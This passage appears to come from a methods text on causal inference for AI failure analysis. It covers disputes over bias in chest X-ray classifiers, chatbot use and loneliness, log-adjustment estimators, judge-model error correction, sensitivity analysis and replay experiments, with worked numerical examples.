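The test would reject the good model and accept the bad one. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the study's assumptions conflict. Trusting the measured gap requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct in every group. But the training labels came from the same records, so they would be largely correct too and could not have taught the model to underdiagnose.

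The direction of the errors narrows the possible explanations a little. The good model in the table appears to overdiagnose the mislabelled group because it finds illness where the record shows none. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found underdiagnosis instead, so a fair model combined with biased labels is not enough to explain their result. Their result would fit a model that has partly learned the doctors' habit, or one that correctly uses different base rates.

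Those two explanations are difficult to separate because the base rates come from the disputed labels. Perhaps 21% of the younger Black women really had nothing wrong with them, or perhaps the true figure was lower because doctors had overlooked disease in some of them. The two explanations also call for different fixes. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for different rates of disease by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs, whereas mislabelled images need new labels.

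### The reply and the later evidence

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second letter in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, which also printed a joint reply to both letters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already answered the point about rates of disease in their 2021 paper. They wrote that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even if the groups differ in how common disease is, because a patient wrongly sent home because of the model's prediction is at a disadvantage whatever the statistical reason. They also opposed giving each group its own cut-off, because groups defined by several traits at once are too small for reliable estimates, people's descriptions of their own race vary, and equalising one kind of error can widen the gap in the other.

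Bernhardt and colleagues anticipated the argument that the cause of a gap between groups makes no difference to patients. They answered that if the labels are biased, one can't tell whether patients in a group are worse off at all. If the labels are sound, the gap harms patients whatever caused it, but one can't tell from the size of the gap whether the labels are sound.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), who included two members of the original team, checked automatic labels in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports that a labeller had marked "no finding", and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Similar software had produced the labels in the Boston data from doctors' reports. The error rate did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, so labelling errors probably did not create the gaps between those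 groups. It did differ by age, and the labels were worst for patients over 80. The radiologist saw only the reports, not the X-rays, so the check could not catch diseases that the original doctor had overlooked.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between Black and White patients depended on the measure. At a fixed cut-off, their model missed disease more often in Black patients but gave them fewer false alarms. It separated healthy from ill patients about equally well in both groups, and its probabilities were about equally accurate. This fits Bernhardt and colleagues' suggestion that the gap comes from where the cut-off falls, though the results rely on the same poor labels.

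To avoid relying on the labels, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with events that hospitals record reliably, such as whether the patient died there. If a model overestimates the health of one group, patients in that group should die more often than other patients with the same predicted chance of being healthy. They saw this for patients of "Other" ethnicity and to some extent between age groups, but not between Black and White patients. This is a rough test because many causes of death in hospital don't show on a chest X-ray. It also assumes that equally ill patients in different groups die equally often, which would not hold if the groups were treated unequally.

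Similar gaps appear in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports an underdiagnosis gap of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 on the Boston data. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found accuracy gaps of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race in a model trained on another of the three collections. It argues that inconsistent labelling is unlikely to be a major cause, because eight radiologists who read X-rays from 500 patients disagreed at similar rates in every group. Disagreement measures how noisy the labels are, but the dispute is about whether they are biased in one direction. Disagreement rates would not reveal such a bias if all eight radiologists overlooked the same disease in the same group.

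In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness if the data accurately represent a population in which health itself is unequal. A model can then be as good as possible for every group and still have different error rates, as with the two women and the single cut-off. If the data do not represent the population because of how patients came to be included, neither a comparison of groups nor a more elaborate statistical test is valid without assumptions about that selection. An analyst who reports a gap between groups should therefore state the assumed causal diagram, including how the labels arose and who got an X-ray.

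### Heavy chatbot use and loneliness

The groups discussed so far existed before anyone used the system, but people can also join a group through how they use it, as "heavy users" of chatbots do. Heavy users tend to report more loneliness, but this doesn't show that long conversations with a chatbot make people lonely, because lonely people may seek out chatbots more often. An association is due to *reverse causation* when the supposed effect brings about the supposed cause.

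Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If 40% of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, the figures look like this:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 80 | 120 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 |
| Share who are lonely | 50% | 14% |

Heavy users are 3.5 times as likely to be lonely. A strict limit on daily use would turn all of them into light users, but 200 people would still be lonely. If the chatbot had comforted some of them, the limit would make things worse.

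*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a randomised trial. OpenAI's researchers used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in the conversations. In the trial, which they ran with researchers at MIT, they used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They needed questionnaires because conversation logs don't record these outcomes. Someone who writes about being lonely, for example, is not necessarily lonelier than someone who doesn't mention it.

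In both the logs and the trial, very heavy use went together with more signs of dependence. The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, but left them largely free to decide how long they talked. Randomisation makes the comparison between versions a causal one. The comparison between heavy and light users is still observational, so it does not experimentally confirm the pattern in the logs, and reverse causation can affect both.

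Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps, because the analyst can compare people who began at the same level, but it does not account for confounders that arise later. For example, a break-up in the second week may lead someone to talk to the chatbot more and also leave them lonelier at the end.

The outcomes can also overlap with the supposed cause. The questionnaire on problematic use asks about preoccupation with ChatGPT and loss of control over using it. People with these symptoms will nearly always be heavy users, so some of the correlation between heavy use and problematic use comes from how problematic use is defined. Loneliness has no such overlap, so its correlation with use is more informative, although it still does not show the direction of causation.

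Newer data have a similar difficulty, as with the unexplained rise in signs of vulnerability among Claude users.

Loneliness and unsafe answers are also separate outcomes. Heavy users may receive many of the unsafe answers about self-harm because distressed people write more and raise the subject more often. In that case, the failure rate per request about self-harm would be the same for heavy and light users, and the safety team would need to fix the answers. If the rate rises as a conversation with the same user gets longer, the length of the conversation may be a cause.

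### Whether a mechanism explains discrimination away

A serious objection to this whole line of research is that a company accused of failing disabled people, Black women or poor patients can use it to reply that the real causes are silence, hair length or the rate of disease. Each explanation may be partly true, but it makes a complaint about unequal treatment sound like a neutral technical detail. The companies often have an interest in the result, as IBM did when its researchers tested the company's own classifier.

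Explaining a gap between groups by a correlated trait often describes how the unequal treatment works. A classifier that takes short hair as a sign of a man applies the same rule to everyone, but it would tend to misclassify more dark-skinned women in the portraits of politicians, where 72% of them had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. Lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, in which a decision depends on the protected trait itself, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more. Showing that skin tone has little effect of its own rebuts a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact.

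A group can be owed a remedy whatever the cause of its higher failure rate. Koenecke and colleagues point out that American law protects people with disabilities from unfair evaluation, including evaluation based on their speech, so an employer who uses biased transcripts to choose among applicants may be breaking the law. The employer can have a person check the transcripts of applicants with aphasia without knowing why Whisper invents text. The unadjusted gap, 1.7% for speakers with aphasia against 1.2% for speakers without it, is the relevant figure for this kind of decision, and an analyst who publishes only the adjusted gap omits the number that the affected people need.

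The mechanism matters more when someone has to design a lasting repair. Zhang and colleagues tried several training methods that push a model towards equal error rates, but these achieved equality only by making the model worse for every group. None of the nine methods in the study did better for the worst-off group than balancing the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise investigating how the data arose before correcting a gap. They say some gaps may be clinically justified, for instance because older patients have several diseases at once and are harder to diagnose.

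That advice is open to the abuse critics fear, because analysts can call a gap "clinically justified" and stop looking. A factor that seems to justify a gap may itself result from unequal treatment. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Black patients in emergency departments were less likely than White patients to get diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for other differences. The rate of disease in a collection of X-rays depends partly on which patients doctors chose to X-ray. An analyst who adjusts for that rate as if it reflected only the patients' health would hide some of the unequal care the analysis was meant to detect.

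## Adjusting log data for other factors

An analyst often has to explain a cluster of failures from logs alone, because the conversations are over and an experiment would take too long or put people at risk. Several methods can still estimate causal effects from logs, but each relies on assumptions that the analyst can rarely confirm from the logs themselves.

### Standardisation, weighting and doubly robust estimates

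Standardisation, the method used in the opening example, averages the failure rates at each value x of the recorded factors, with the same weights for both languages:

Σ_x P(failure | trait, x) P(x)

With topic as x, it gave 1.4% for each language, instead of the raw 3.2% for Swahili and 0.95% for English.

A real log has many factors besides topic, and most combinations of country, hour, app version and conversation length contain few conversations or none. The analyst therefore fits a model that predicts failure from the trait and the other factors, instead of reading rates off a table. The analyst then uses the model to make two predictions for every conversation in the log, one as if it had been in Swahili and one as if it had been in English, and averages each set.

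Inverse-probability weighting starts from the trait instead of the failure. The analyst estimates the probability that a conversation with factors x has the trait, which statisticians call the *propensity score*. Each conversation then counts as 1 divided by the probability of the language it was actually in:

(1/n) Σ_i 1(trait_i = t) × failure_i / P(trait = t | x_i)

The term 1(trait_i = t) is 1 for conversations in the language t and 0 for the rest. For Swahili, the calculation looks like this:

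| | Medical | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations in Swahili | 60% | 10% |
| Weight of each Swahili conversation | 1.67 | 10 |
| Swahili failures | 600 | 40 |
| Weighted failures | 1,000 | 400 |

The weighted total is 1,400 failures per 100,000 conversations, or 1.4% again. Non-medical conversations are rare in Swahili, so each one counts as ten.

Both methods depend on a model that may be wrong. A doubly robust estimate uses both models and is right, in a large enough log, if either of them is. It takes the predicted failure rate m(x) for the language t and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors:

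(1/n) Σ_i [ m(x_i) + 1(trait_i = t) × (failure_i − m(x_i)) / P(trait = t | x_i) ]

Suppose the failure model ignores topic and predicts a 3.2% failure rate for every Swahili conversation. It predicts 384 medical failures when there were 600, and 256 failures on other topics when there were 40. The errors (actual minus predicted) are therefore +216 and −216, which become +360 and −2,160 after weighting. Their sum, −1,800, is −1.8% of 100,000 conversations, and adding it to 3.2% gives the correct rate of 1.4%. If instead the failure model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors within each topic add up to zero, so the estimate is still correct. If both models ignore topic, the estimate is 3.2%, the raw rate.

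Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that methodologists now prefer such combinations to either method alone. *Double machine learning* extends the idea to flexible models with many factors. It fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that they can't memorise the cases they correct. Frauen and colleagues recommend it for comparing language models on logged prompts. They also cite work in which correcting for a router's past choices substantially improved its later ones.

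### What has to be true

All of these estimators require the log to contain every confounder, or at least enough factors to block every confounding path. This is more plausible for some traits than for others. If a router chooses a model from the prompt alone, a log that keeps the prompt contains the basis for that choice. But when a user switches to Swahili because she is frightened, the log doesn't record her fear. Even for routers, Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough.

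The groups must also overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation occurs in both languages. Suppose only 80 of the 80,000 non-medical conversations were in Swahili. Each would have a weight of 1,000, and a single failure among them would add a percentage point to the Swahili rate. Imbens and Xu describe the common remedy of dropping cases with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. They think this kind of trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator. After trimming, the result applies only to the kinds of conversation that remain.

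Finally, x must not include mediators or colliders. The formulas do not prevent this mistake, which hid 450 failures in the cut-off version of the opening example.

For agents, the same factor can be a confounder for the effect of one step and a mediator for the effect of another. Suppose an agent opens a file, sees an error message and then runs a risky command. The message is a confounder for the effect of the command, because it may influence both the choice of command and the outcome. It is also a mediator for the effect of opening the file. An ordinary adjustment for the message in both steps will distort one of the estimates. Frauen and colleagues point to methods that handle a sequence of decisions step by step, but describe their use on agent logs as an open problem.

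### When the text reveals the trait

An analyst who finds topic labels too crude may want to adjust for the whole text by converting each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and using those numbers as x. But the text also determines the language. Given a Swahili text, the probability of Swahili is 1 and the probability of English is 0, so no English conversation has the same text to serve as a comparison.

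Gui and Veitch (2022) study the same problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, using the example of whether a rude email gets a slower reply than a polite one. Adjusting only for the parts of the text that matter for the outcome can restore overlap. They train a language model to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude. They then adjust for those two predictions instead of the text. Emails with the same pair of predictions can still differ in politeness, so polite and rude emails can be compared.

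This adjustment works only if the text contains every common cause of the trait and the outcome, and if the parts of the text that carry the confounding do not by themselves reveal whether the trait is present. It also estimates only the trait's direct effect, which excludes any effect the trait has by changing those other parts. In Gui and Veitch's tests, a simpler method that used only the outcome predictions was badly biased, and its uncertainty intervals almost never contained the true value.

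Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, describe a trade-off in how much information a text embedding captures. A rich embedding predicts the trait perfectly, which leaves no overlap between texts with and without the trait, but a poor one misses some of the confounding. They subtract whatever the trait predicts from the embedding and adjust for the remainder. In tests with partly simulated data, this came much closer to the true effects than adjusting for the full embedding. However, they designed the method for experiments in which researchers generate the texts and assign them to readers at random. In a log where Swahili conversations are more often medical, subtracting everything that language predicts could also remove the difference in topic that the analyst needs to adjust for.

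Overlap can appear to fail even when it holds. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulates texts in which a single hidden factor influences the trait and both groups overlap by design. Adjusting for all the words still made the estimated probabilities of having the trait unstable, because irrelevant words happened to predict the trait in the sample.

When comparing languages, a practical compromise is to translate each user's first message into English, remove names and places, and have a judge model assign one of perhaps fifty topics without seeing the original. The label is then based only on text written before the chatbot answered, and it reveals little about the original language. Such broad topics improve overlap between the languages but leave some confounding, because "medicine" may still combine routine questions with questions about doses.

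### Staged rollouts

If a product change reaches some users before others, the analyst can subtract the change in failures among users who did not get it. This is difference-in-differences, the method that could have isolated the effect of hiding Claude Code's reasoning:

effect = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its app in Kenya in March and in Tanzania in April. From February to March, the failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.9% in Kenya and from 1.2% to 1.5% in Tanzania. The estimated effect of the new version is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 percentage points. Kenya's higher starting rate does not affect this estimate, because permanent differences between the countries cancel out.

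The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that Kenya's rate would have risen by the same 0.3 points as Tanzania's without the release. This assumption would fail if an election made Kenyans ask different questions in March. It would also fail if the two rates tend to rise by the same proportion rather than the same number of points. Tanzania's rate rose by a quarter, and if Kenya's would also have risen by a quarter, to 2.5%, the effect is only 0.4 points. Data from earlier months can show whether the two rates used to move together in points or in proportion, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

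Developers don't choose the first users to get a fix at random. If a developer sends a fix first to the region where failures have just spiked, the rate there will probably fall even if the fix doesn't work. Labour economists call a version of this the Ashenfelter dip. People tend to enter job training after an unusually bad year, so their earnings would partly recover without the training.

From April, Tanzania also has the release, so its data no longer show what happens without it. If the effect grows over time, an analyst who keeps using one country as the control for the other can get the wrong answer. For example, the estimate for Tanzania would subtract any growth still under way in Kenya. Users who have not yet received the release are a safer comparison.

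### Outages and rate limits

Adjustment may not fully account for routing, because routers may send harder requests to the larger model for reasons the log does not contain. But some requests change route for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If the larger model reaches its rate limit (the maximum number of requests it accepts in a period), the system sends even hard requests to the smaller one. The limit can then serve as an *instrumental variable*, a variable that affects the treatment (here, which model handles the request) but has no other connection with the outcome.

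Suppose these are the records for two sets of 100,000 requests:

| | Normal operation | During rate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to the smaller model | 30% | 80% |
| Failures | 1,000 (1.0%) | 1,300 (1.3%) |

In normal operation, the larger model failed on 1.2% of its requests and the smaller one on 0.5%, so the smaller model looks safer. The instrument gives the opposite answer:

effect of the smaller model = (1.3% − 1.0%) / (80% − 30%) = 0.6 percentage points

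Moving half of the traffic added 0.3 points to the overall rate, so moving a request to the smaller model added 0.6 points on average. This average covers only the requests that changed route, and it assumes that the limit never moves a request in the other direction.

The estimate also assumes that requests are similar in both periods and that the rate limit affects failures only through the route. But rate limits tend to take effect at busy hours, when different people may be asking about different things. An overloaded system may also cut conversations short, and impatient users may resend requests. If harder requests at busy hours added 0.1 points to the failure rate, the division would double that error and make the estimate 0.2 points too high. A sudden hardware fault in the middle of an ordinary afternoon is therefore a better instrument than a daily limit.

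Confounding can also hide an effect. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulation of headline quality, not safety. Each unit of cheerfulness in the wording raises a headline's score by 1, and each unit of popularity of the teams in the story raises it by 0.1. But popularity drops by 10.5 for each unit of cheerfulness, to imitate sad events that attract an audience, so cheerfulness and score are almost unrelated in the data (1 − 1.05 = −0.05). A model trained on the raw scores wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the 0.45 of an untrained model. Giving the model popularity as an extra input hardly helped. Average sentiment reached 0.85 when Loghmani estimated popularity's contribution with an instrumental variable and subtracted it from the scores before training.

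### Correcting the judge model

The methods so far assume that the failure labels in the log are correct. In practice, a judge model assigns these labels, and it may make more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose that 0.5% of conversations fail in each of two languages, English and Swahili, and that the judge catches 90% of the failures in each. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless English conversations and 2% of harmless Swahili ones.

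measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

English: 0.5% × 0.9 + 99.5% × 0.5% = 0.95%

Swahili: 0.5% × 0.9 + 99.5% × 2% = 2.4%

The Swahili rate looks 2.6 times as high although the true rates are equal. When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate produces more flags than the real failures do. Collecting more conversations would not remove this error.

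If the analyst knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation for the true rate removes the bias:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The judge's error rates have to come from the same language as the figure being corrected. Correcting the Swahili figure with the English false-positive rate would give 2.2%, more than four times the true rate. The error rates also have to be precise. If people check 500 harmless Swahili conversations and the judge has flagged 2% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points either way, which is far too wide for correcting a rate of 2.4%.

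Choosing carefully which conversations people read makes human review more efficient. Swahili and English conversations need separate samples. In a log of 20,000 Swahili conversations, this judge would flag 488, of which 90 are failures and 398 are harmless. It would miss 10 more failures among the other 19,512. Human reviewers could read all 488 flagged conversations and a random 2,000 of the rest, where they would expect to find about one missed failure. Multiplying that one by 9.8 (19,512 divided by 2,000) gives about 10, and adding the 90 gives 100 failures, or 0.5%. The standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.14 if the reviewers had read the same number of conversations at random.

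Frauen and colleagues discuss *prediction-powered inference*, a related family of methods that combines many machine labels with a small human sample and provides valid margins of error. They say the size of the gains in practice remains unclear. The simplest version adds the average difference between human and machine labels to the machine's rate. With this judge, that would be less precise than using the human labels alone. For 2,000 random Swahili conversations, the standard error would be 0.32 points instead of 0.16, because the false alarms add so much noise. More refined versions give a poor judge less weight.

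None of this helps if the human labels have the same bias as the judge. Reviewers who read Swahili as a second language may overlook the same omitted drug warnings as the judge, much as the chest X-ray labels may have included doctors' errors.

### How strong an unrecorded factor would have to be

No log contains every confounder, but an analyst can calculate how strong a missing one would need to be. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made an early argument of this kind about smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, generalised it to any number of unrecorded factors of any form. Let *a* be how many times as common the factor is in one group as in the other, and *b* how many times as likely it makes a failure. The largest ratio of failure rates that it could create by itself is:

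a × b / (a + b − 1)

The *E-value* is the strength that both links would need, if they were equally strong, to explain away an observed ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

This is about 6.2 for the ratio of 3.4 (3.37 before rounding) in the opening example. An unrecorded factor could account for the whole gap between Swahili and English if both its links were 6.2, but not if both were weaker.

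One link can be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger. Medical topics are 6 times as common in Swahili conversations as in English ones (60% against 10%) and make failure 10 times as likely (5% against 0.5%). The bound is 6 × 10 / (6 + 10 − 1) = 4, which exceeds 3.4, so topic is enough to explain the gap even though its link with language is below the E-value of 6.2. Anyone who read the E-value as a minimum for each link would have wrongly ruled out topic. Topic would create the full ratio of 4 only if every Swahili conversation and a sixth of the English ones were medical.

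If a factor were only 4 times as common in Swahili, it would have to make failure 16 times as likely to explain the gap. If either ratio were below 3.37, the factor could not explain the gap, however large the other ratio was.

An E-value of 6.2 does not show whether such a factor exists. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name the likely unrecorded factors and compare the E-value with the strength of the factors they did measure. It also recommends reporting an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. Here the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3.0 to 3.7, and the E-value for the lower end is 5.5.

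Leaving out a factor can bias an estimate in either direction. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, want to estimate from incident data how much more harm failures cause as systems become more automated. They note that companies may test their most automated systems more rigorously, which would make automation look less dangerous than it is. Highly automated systems may also handle more decisions and encounter more unusual cases, which would make automation look more dangerous than it is.

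E-values account only for confounding. In the last example, the judge model's errors produced a ratio of 2.6, with an E-value of 4.6, even though there was no confounder.

### Negative controls

Laboratory scientists often include a condition in which nothing should happen, and investigate if something does. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes how epidemiologists apply this idea to records. A negative control outcome is one that the trait does not affect but the suspected source of bias does. If the trait and the control outcome still correlate after adjustment, some bias remains.

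When a router chooses between two models, the urgency of the user's first message can be used to check the adjustment, because the user writes it before either model answers. If the larger model's conversations still begin with more urgent messages after the analyst adjusts for topic and length, the adjustment missed some difference between the requests, and that difference probably affects the failure rates.

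A similar check can reveal unequal reporting. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* advises choosing an outcome that people notice, or fail to notice, for the same reasons as the outcome of interest. Suppose server records show that a fault produced an error page in 2% of conversations in each language. If English speakers report 8% of those errors and Swahili speakers 2%, the fourfold difference comes from reporting. But an error page is easier to notice than a missing drug warning, so this control would detect a difference in willingness to complain but could miss a difference in the ability to notice failures.

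In Loghmani's study of the question site Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays got higher scores than those posted on Fridays, more likely because more people were reading than because the answers were better. Questions, which in effect served as a negative control, showed the same pattern, and their scores followed the number of views. To test how training on such data would affect a model, Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model to prefer high-scoring answers. The word "Happy" appeared in 21.2% of its answers, compared with 13.7% for a model that simply imitated the data, so preference training had amplified the weekday effect.

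*Negative controls*, an article on the method's limits, warns that a control can correlate with the trait because of selection or measurement error that does not affect the main comparison, or show no correlation because two biases cancel out. Some researchers therefore use many controls and treat the spread of the results as a measure of typical bias. This approach assumes that the bias in the main comparison comes from the same bell-shaped distribution as the biases in the controls. Bots and colleagues cite an early application that used 37 controls in one case and 67 in another.

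### Bounds for unreported failures

When cases are missing, the analyst can ask what the result would be if the missing cases were as good or as bad as possible. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. For failures among conversations that users may or may not rate, the bounds are:

P(failure and rated) ≤ P(failure) ≤ P(failure and rated) + P(not rated)

If users rate 500 of 10,000 conversations and 40 of those are failures, the overall failure rate is between 0.4% and 95.4%. This range is useless for most purposes, but any narrower range depends on an assumption. An analyst who assumes that unrated conversations fail no more often than rated ones can lower the upper bound to 8%.

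Partial knowledge of reporting rates helps more. The database in the earlier example held 200 failures from group A's 100,000 conversations and 50 from group B's 20,000. Suppose the analyst knows only that each group reports between 5% and 25% of its failures. The true failure rate is then between 0.8% and 4% for A and between 1% and 5% for B, so either group could have the higher rate. If a survey showed that A reports at least 15% of its failures and B at most 10%, A's rate would be at most about 1.3% and B's at least 2.5%. The analyst could then conclude that B has more failures per conversation without knowing either rate exactly.

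The same reasoning applies to confounding, where the missing cases are the outcomes that the conversations would have had in the other language. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives a formula by Arvid Sjölander for the range of true ratios that fit the data without any assumption about confounders. In the opening example, that range is 0.03 to 106, so the log alone isn't enough to tell whether writing in Swahili raises or lowers the risk. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes an intermediate approach, in which the analyst varies an assumption about how far the unseen outcomes differ from the seen ones and checks how the estimate changes.

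### Comparisons with experiments

Researchers can test an adjustment method by comparing its estimates with the result of a randomised experiment. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that gave job training to people with poor employment prospects. Organisers had randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, and the experiment showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the regression methods of the time. Imbens and Xu recount that his estimates varied widely and were often large and negative.

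The men in the programme overlapped poorly with the two main survey groups. They had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the survey groups. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores and an extra year of earnings data to keep only the survey members who resembled the trainees. For a subset of the trainees, their estimates came close to the experimental result.

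Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that modern methods give similar answers once the groups overlap. But they also ran a placebo test, a kind of negative control that estimates the "effect" of training on earnings before the programme began. The true effect is zero, but most of the estimates were not. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence of a causal effect, since they can all omit the same confounder.

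Online advertising provides a harder test with far more data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022, *Close Enough?*) studied 663 randomised experiments on Facebook, with 7.9 billion user records. Two of them worked at universities and the third at Meta, Facebook's owner. Some people in each test group never saw the ad, so the researchers used the random assignment as an instrument to calculate the ad's effect on those who did. They then set aside the control groups and compared people in the test groups who had seen the ad with those who had not, adjusting for over 5,000 features such as age, interests and past purchases.

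| Outcome | Median increase, experiment | Double machine learning | Matching on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experiment's result than a raw comparison did roughly four times out of five, but its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to missing data than to the models. Facebook picks each ad through an auction that depends on the bids and predictions at that moment, which platforms do not normally store. Errors were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers, where few people would have bought anything without the ad and there was less selection bias to correct.

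Loghmani ran a smaller test with headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different versions of each headline to random groups of readers. A model trained on the experiments ranked a better headline above a worse one 82% of the time. A model trained on only one version from each experiment, as an ordinary log would contain, did so 74% of the time. The second model also had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. Its best setting was hard to find without experimental data, because the model could score better on held-out logs by learning which months had more clicks.

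Routing between models resembles the advertising case, since an automatic system makes the choice using information that the log may not include. An AI company can do better than Facebook did if it stores the router's inputs and the probability of each choice, which is far easier with a handful of models than with billions of ad auctions. Comparisons between groups of users are closer to LaLonde's surveys, because people differ in ways that server logs don't record.

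Errors that remain after adjustment matter less when the effect is large. In advertising, adjusted estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4, judging by the medians for double machine learning (1.24 instead of 1.05 for purchases, and 1.83 instead of 1.29 for early steps). An error by a factor of 1.4 would be far larger than a 5% difference in failures between two model versions, but correcting for it would only lower a ratio from 3.4 to about 2.4. Some campaigns had much larger errors, however, and nobody has published a comparable set of tests for safety failures in chatbot logs.

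## Replays and experiments that separate the trait from the mechanism

Adjusting log data can only estimate what would have happened if a request had been different. An AI developer can test this with a *replay*, which means running the system again on the same stored input with one feature changed and seeing how often the other outcome occurs. Researchers in medicine and economics mostly cannot do this. A replay also removes confounding by the user's circumstances, because the investigator decides which version of the request the system receives.

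### Rerunning the unchanged request

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request may fail on one run and succeed on the next. An investigator who forgets this can appear to fix almost any failure. Suppose a team collects 1,000 medical requests that failed, adds a new safety instruction and runs them again. If every medical request has a 5% chance of failing, with or without the instruction, only about 50 will fail the second time. The team also needs to rerun the same requests without the instruction, and to include requests that did not fail.

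Even an edit that should not matter changes some of a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

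Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that gender and writing style influence a model's advice. They compared the effect of each edit to gender or style with that of a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. The edit had a larger effect in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which involved more colourful wording and the smaller of two models. Rerunning the original text was too weak a control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit's effect exceeded the models' ordinary variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

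But equal rates of changed answers do not rule out bias. A paraphrase might send 70 of 1,000 patients to hospital instead of keeping them at home, and keep 70 others at home instead of sending them to hospital. A gender swap might send 20 and keep 120 at home. Both change 140 answers, but only the swap reduces the number of patients sent to hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a regression that measures the direction of the change. In a test with short biographies, the regression showed that changing a man into a woman consistently shifted the model's answers from "professor" towards "nurse", although the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The triage study also had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed real effects.

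### Crossing topic with language

In the opening example, the overall failure rate was 0.95% in English and 3.2% in Swahili. Topic alone could produce those two figures, as could language alone, or a fault that affects only medical requests in Swahili. A *crossed replay* can tell these explanations apart. The investigator draws medical and other requests from the log, prepares an English and a Swahili version of each, and runs all of them through the chatbot. The expected failure rates are:

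| Explanation | Medical, English | Medical, Swahili | Other, English | Other, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Language | 0.95% | 3.2% | 0.95% | 3.2% |
| Interaction of the two | 0.95% | 4.7% | 0.95% | 0.95% |

The topic labels in the log already favoured the first explanation, since both languages had the same failure rate within each topic. But different people wrote the English and the Swahili requests. Suppose that writing in Swahili doubles the failure rate, and that English speakers ask medical questions that are twice as risky as those Swahili speakers ask. The two differences would cancel out, and the log would show a 5% failure rate for medical questions in both languages. In a replay, the English speakers' medical questions would fail 5% of the time in English and 10% in Swahili.

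To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about 430 runs in each language. For other topics, where the same doubling would raise the rate from 0.5% to 1%, about 4,700 runs are necessary. Both numbers come from the standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

runs per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

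The formula assumes independent runs. Running 43 requests ten times each also gives 430 runs, but the result would depend heavily on which 43 requests the investigator picked. Using more requests is therefore better than repeating a few.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% on medical topics and from 0.5% to 1% on others, there is an interaction when the change is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured as a ratio. The investigator should choose the scale before running the replay.

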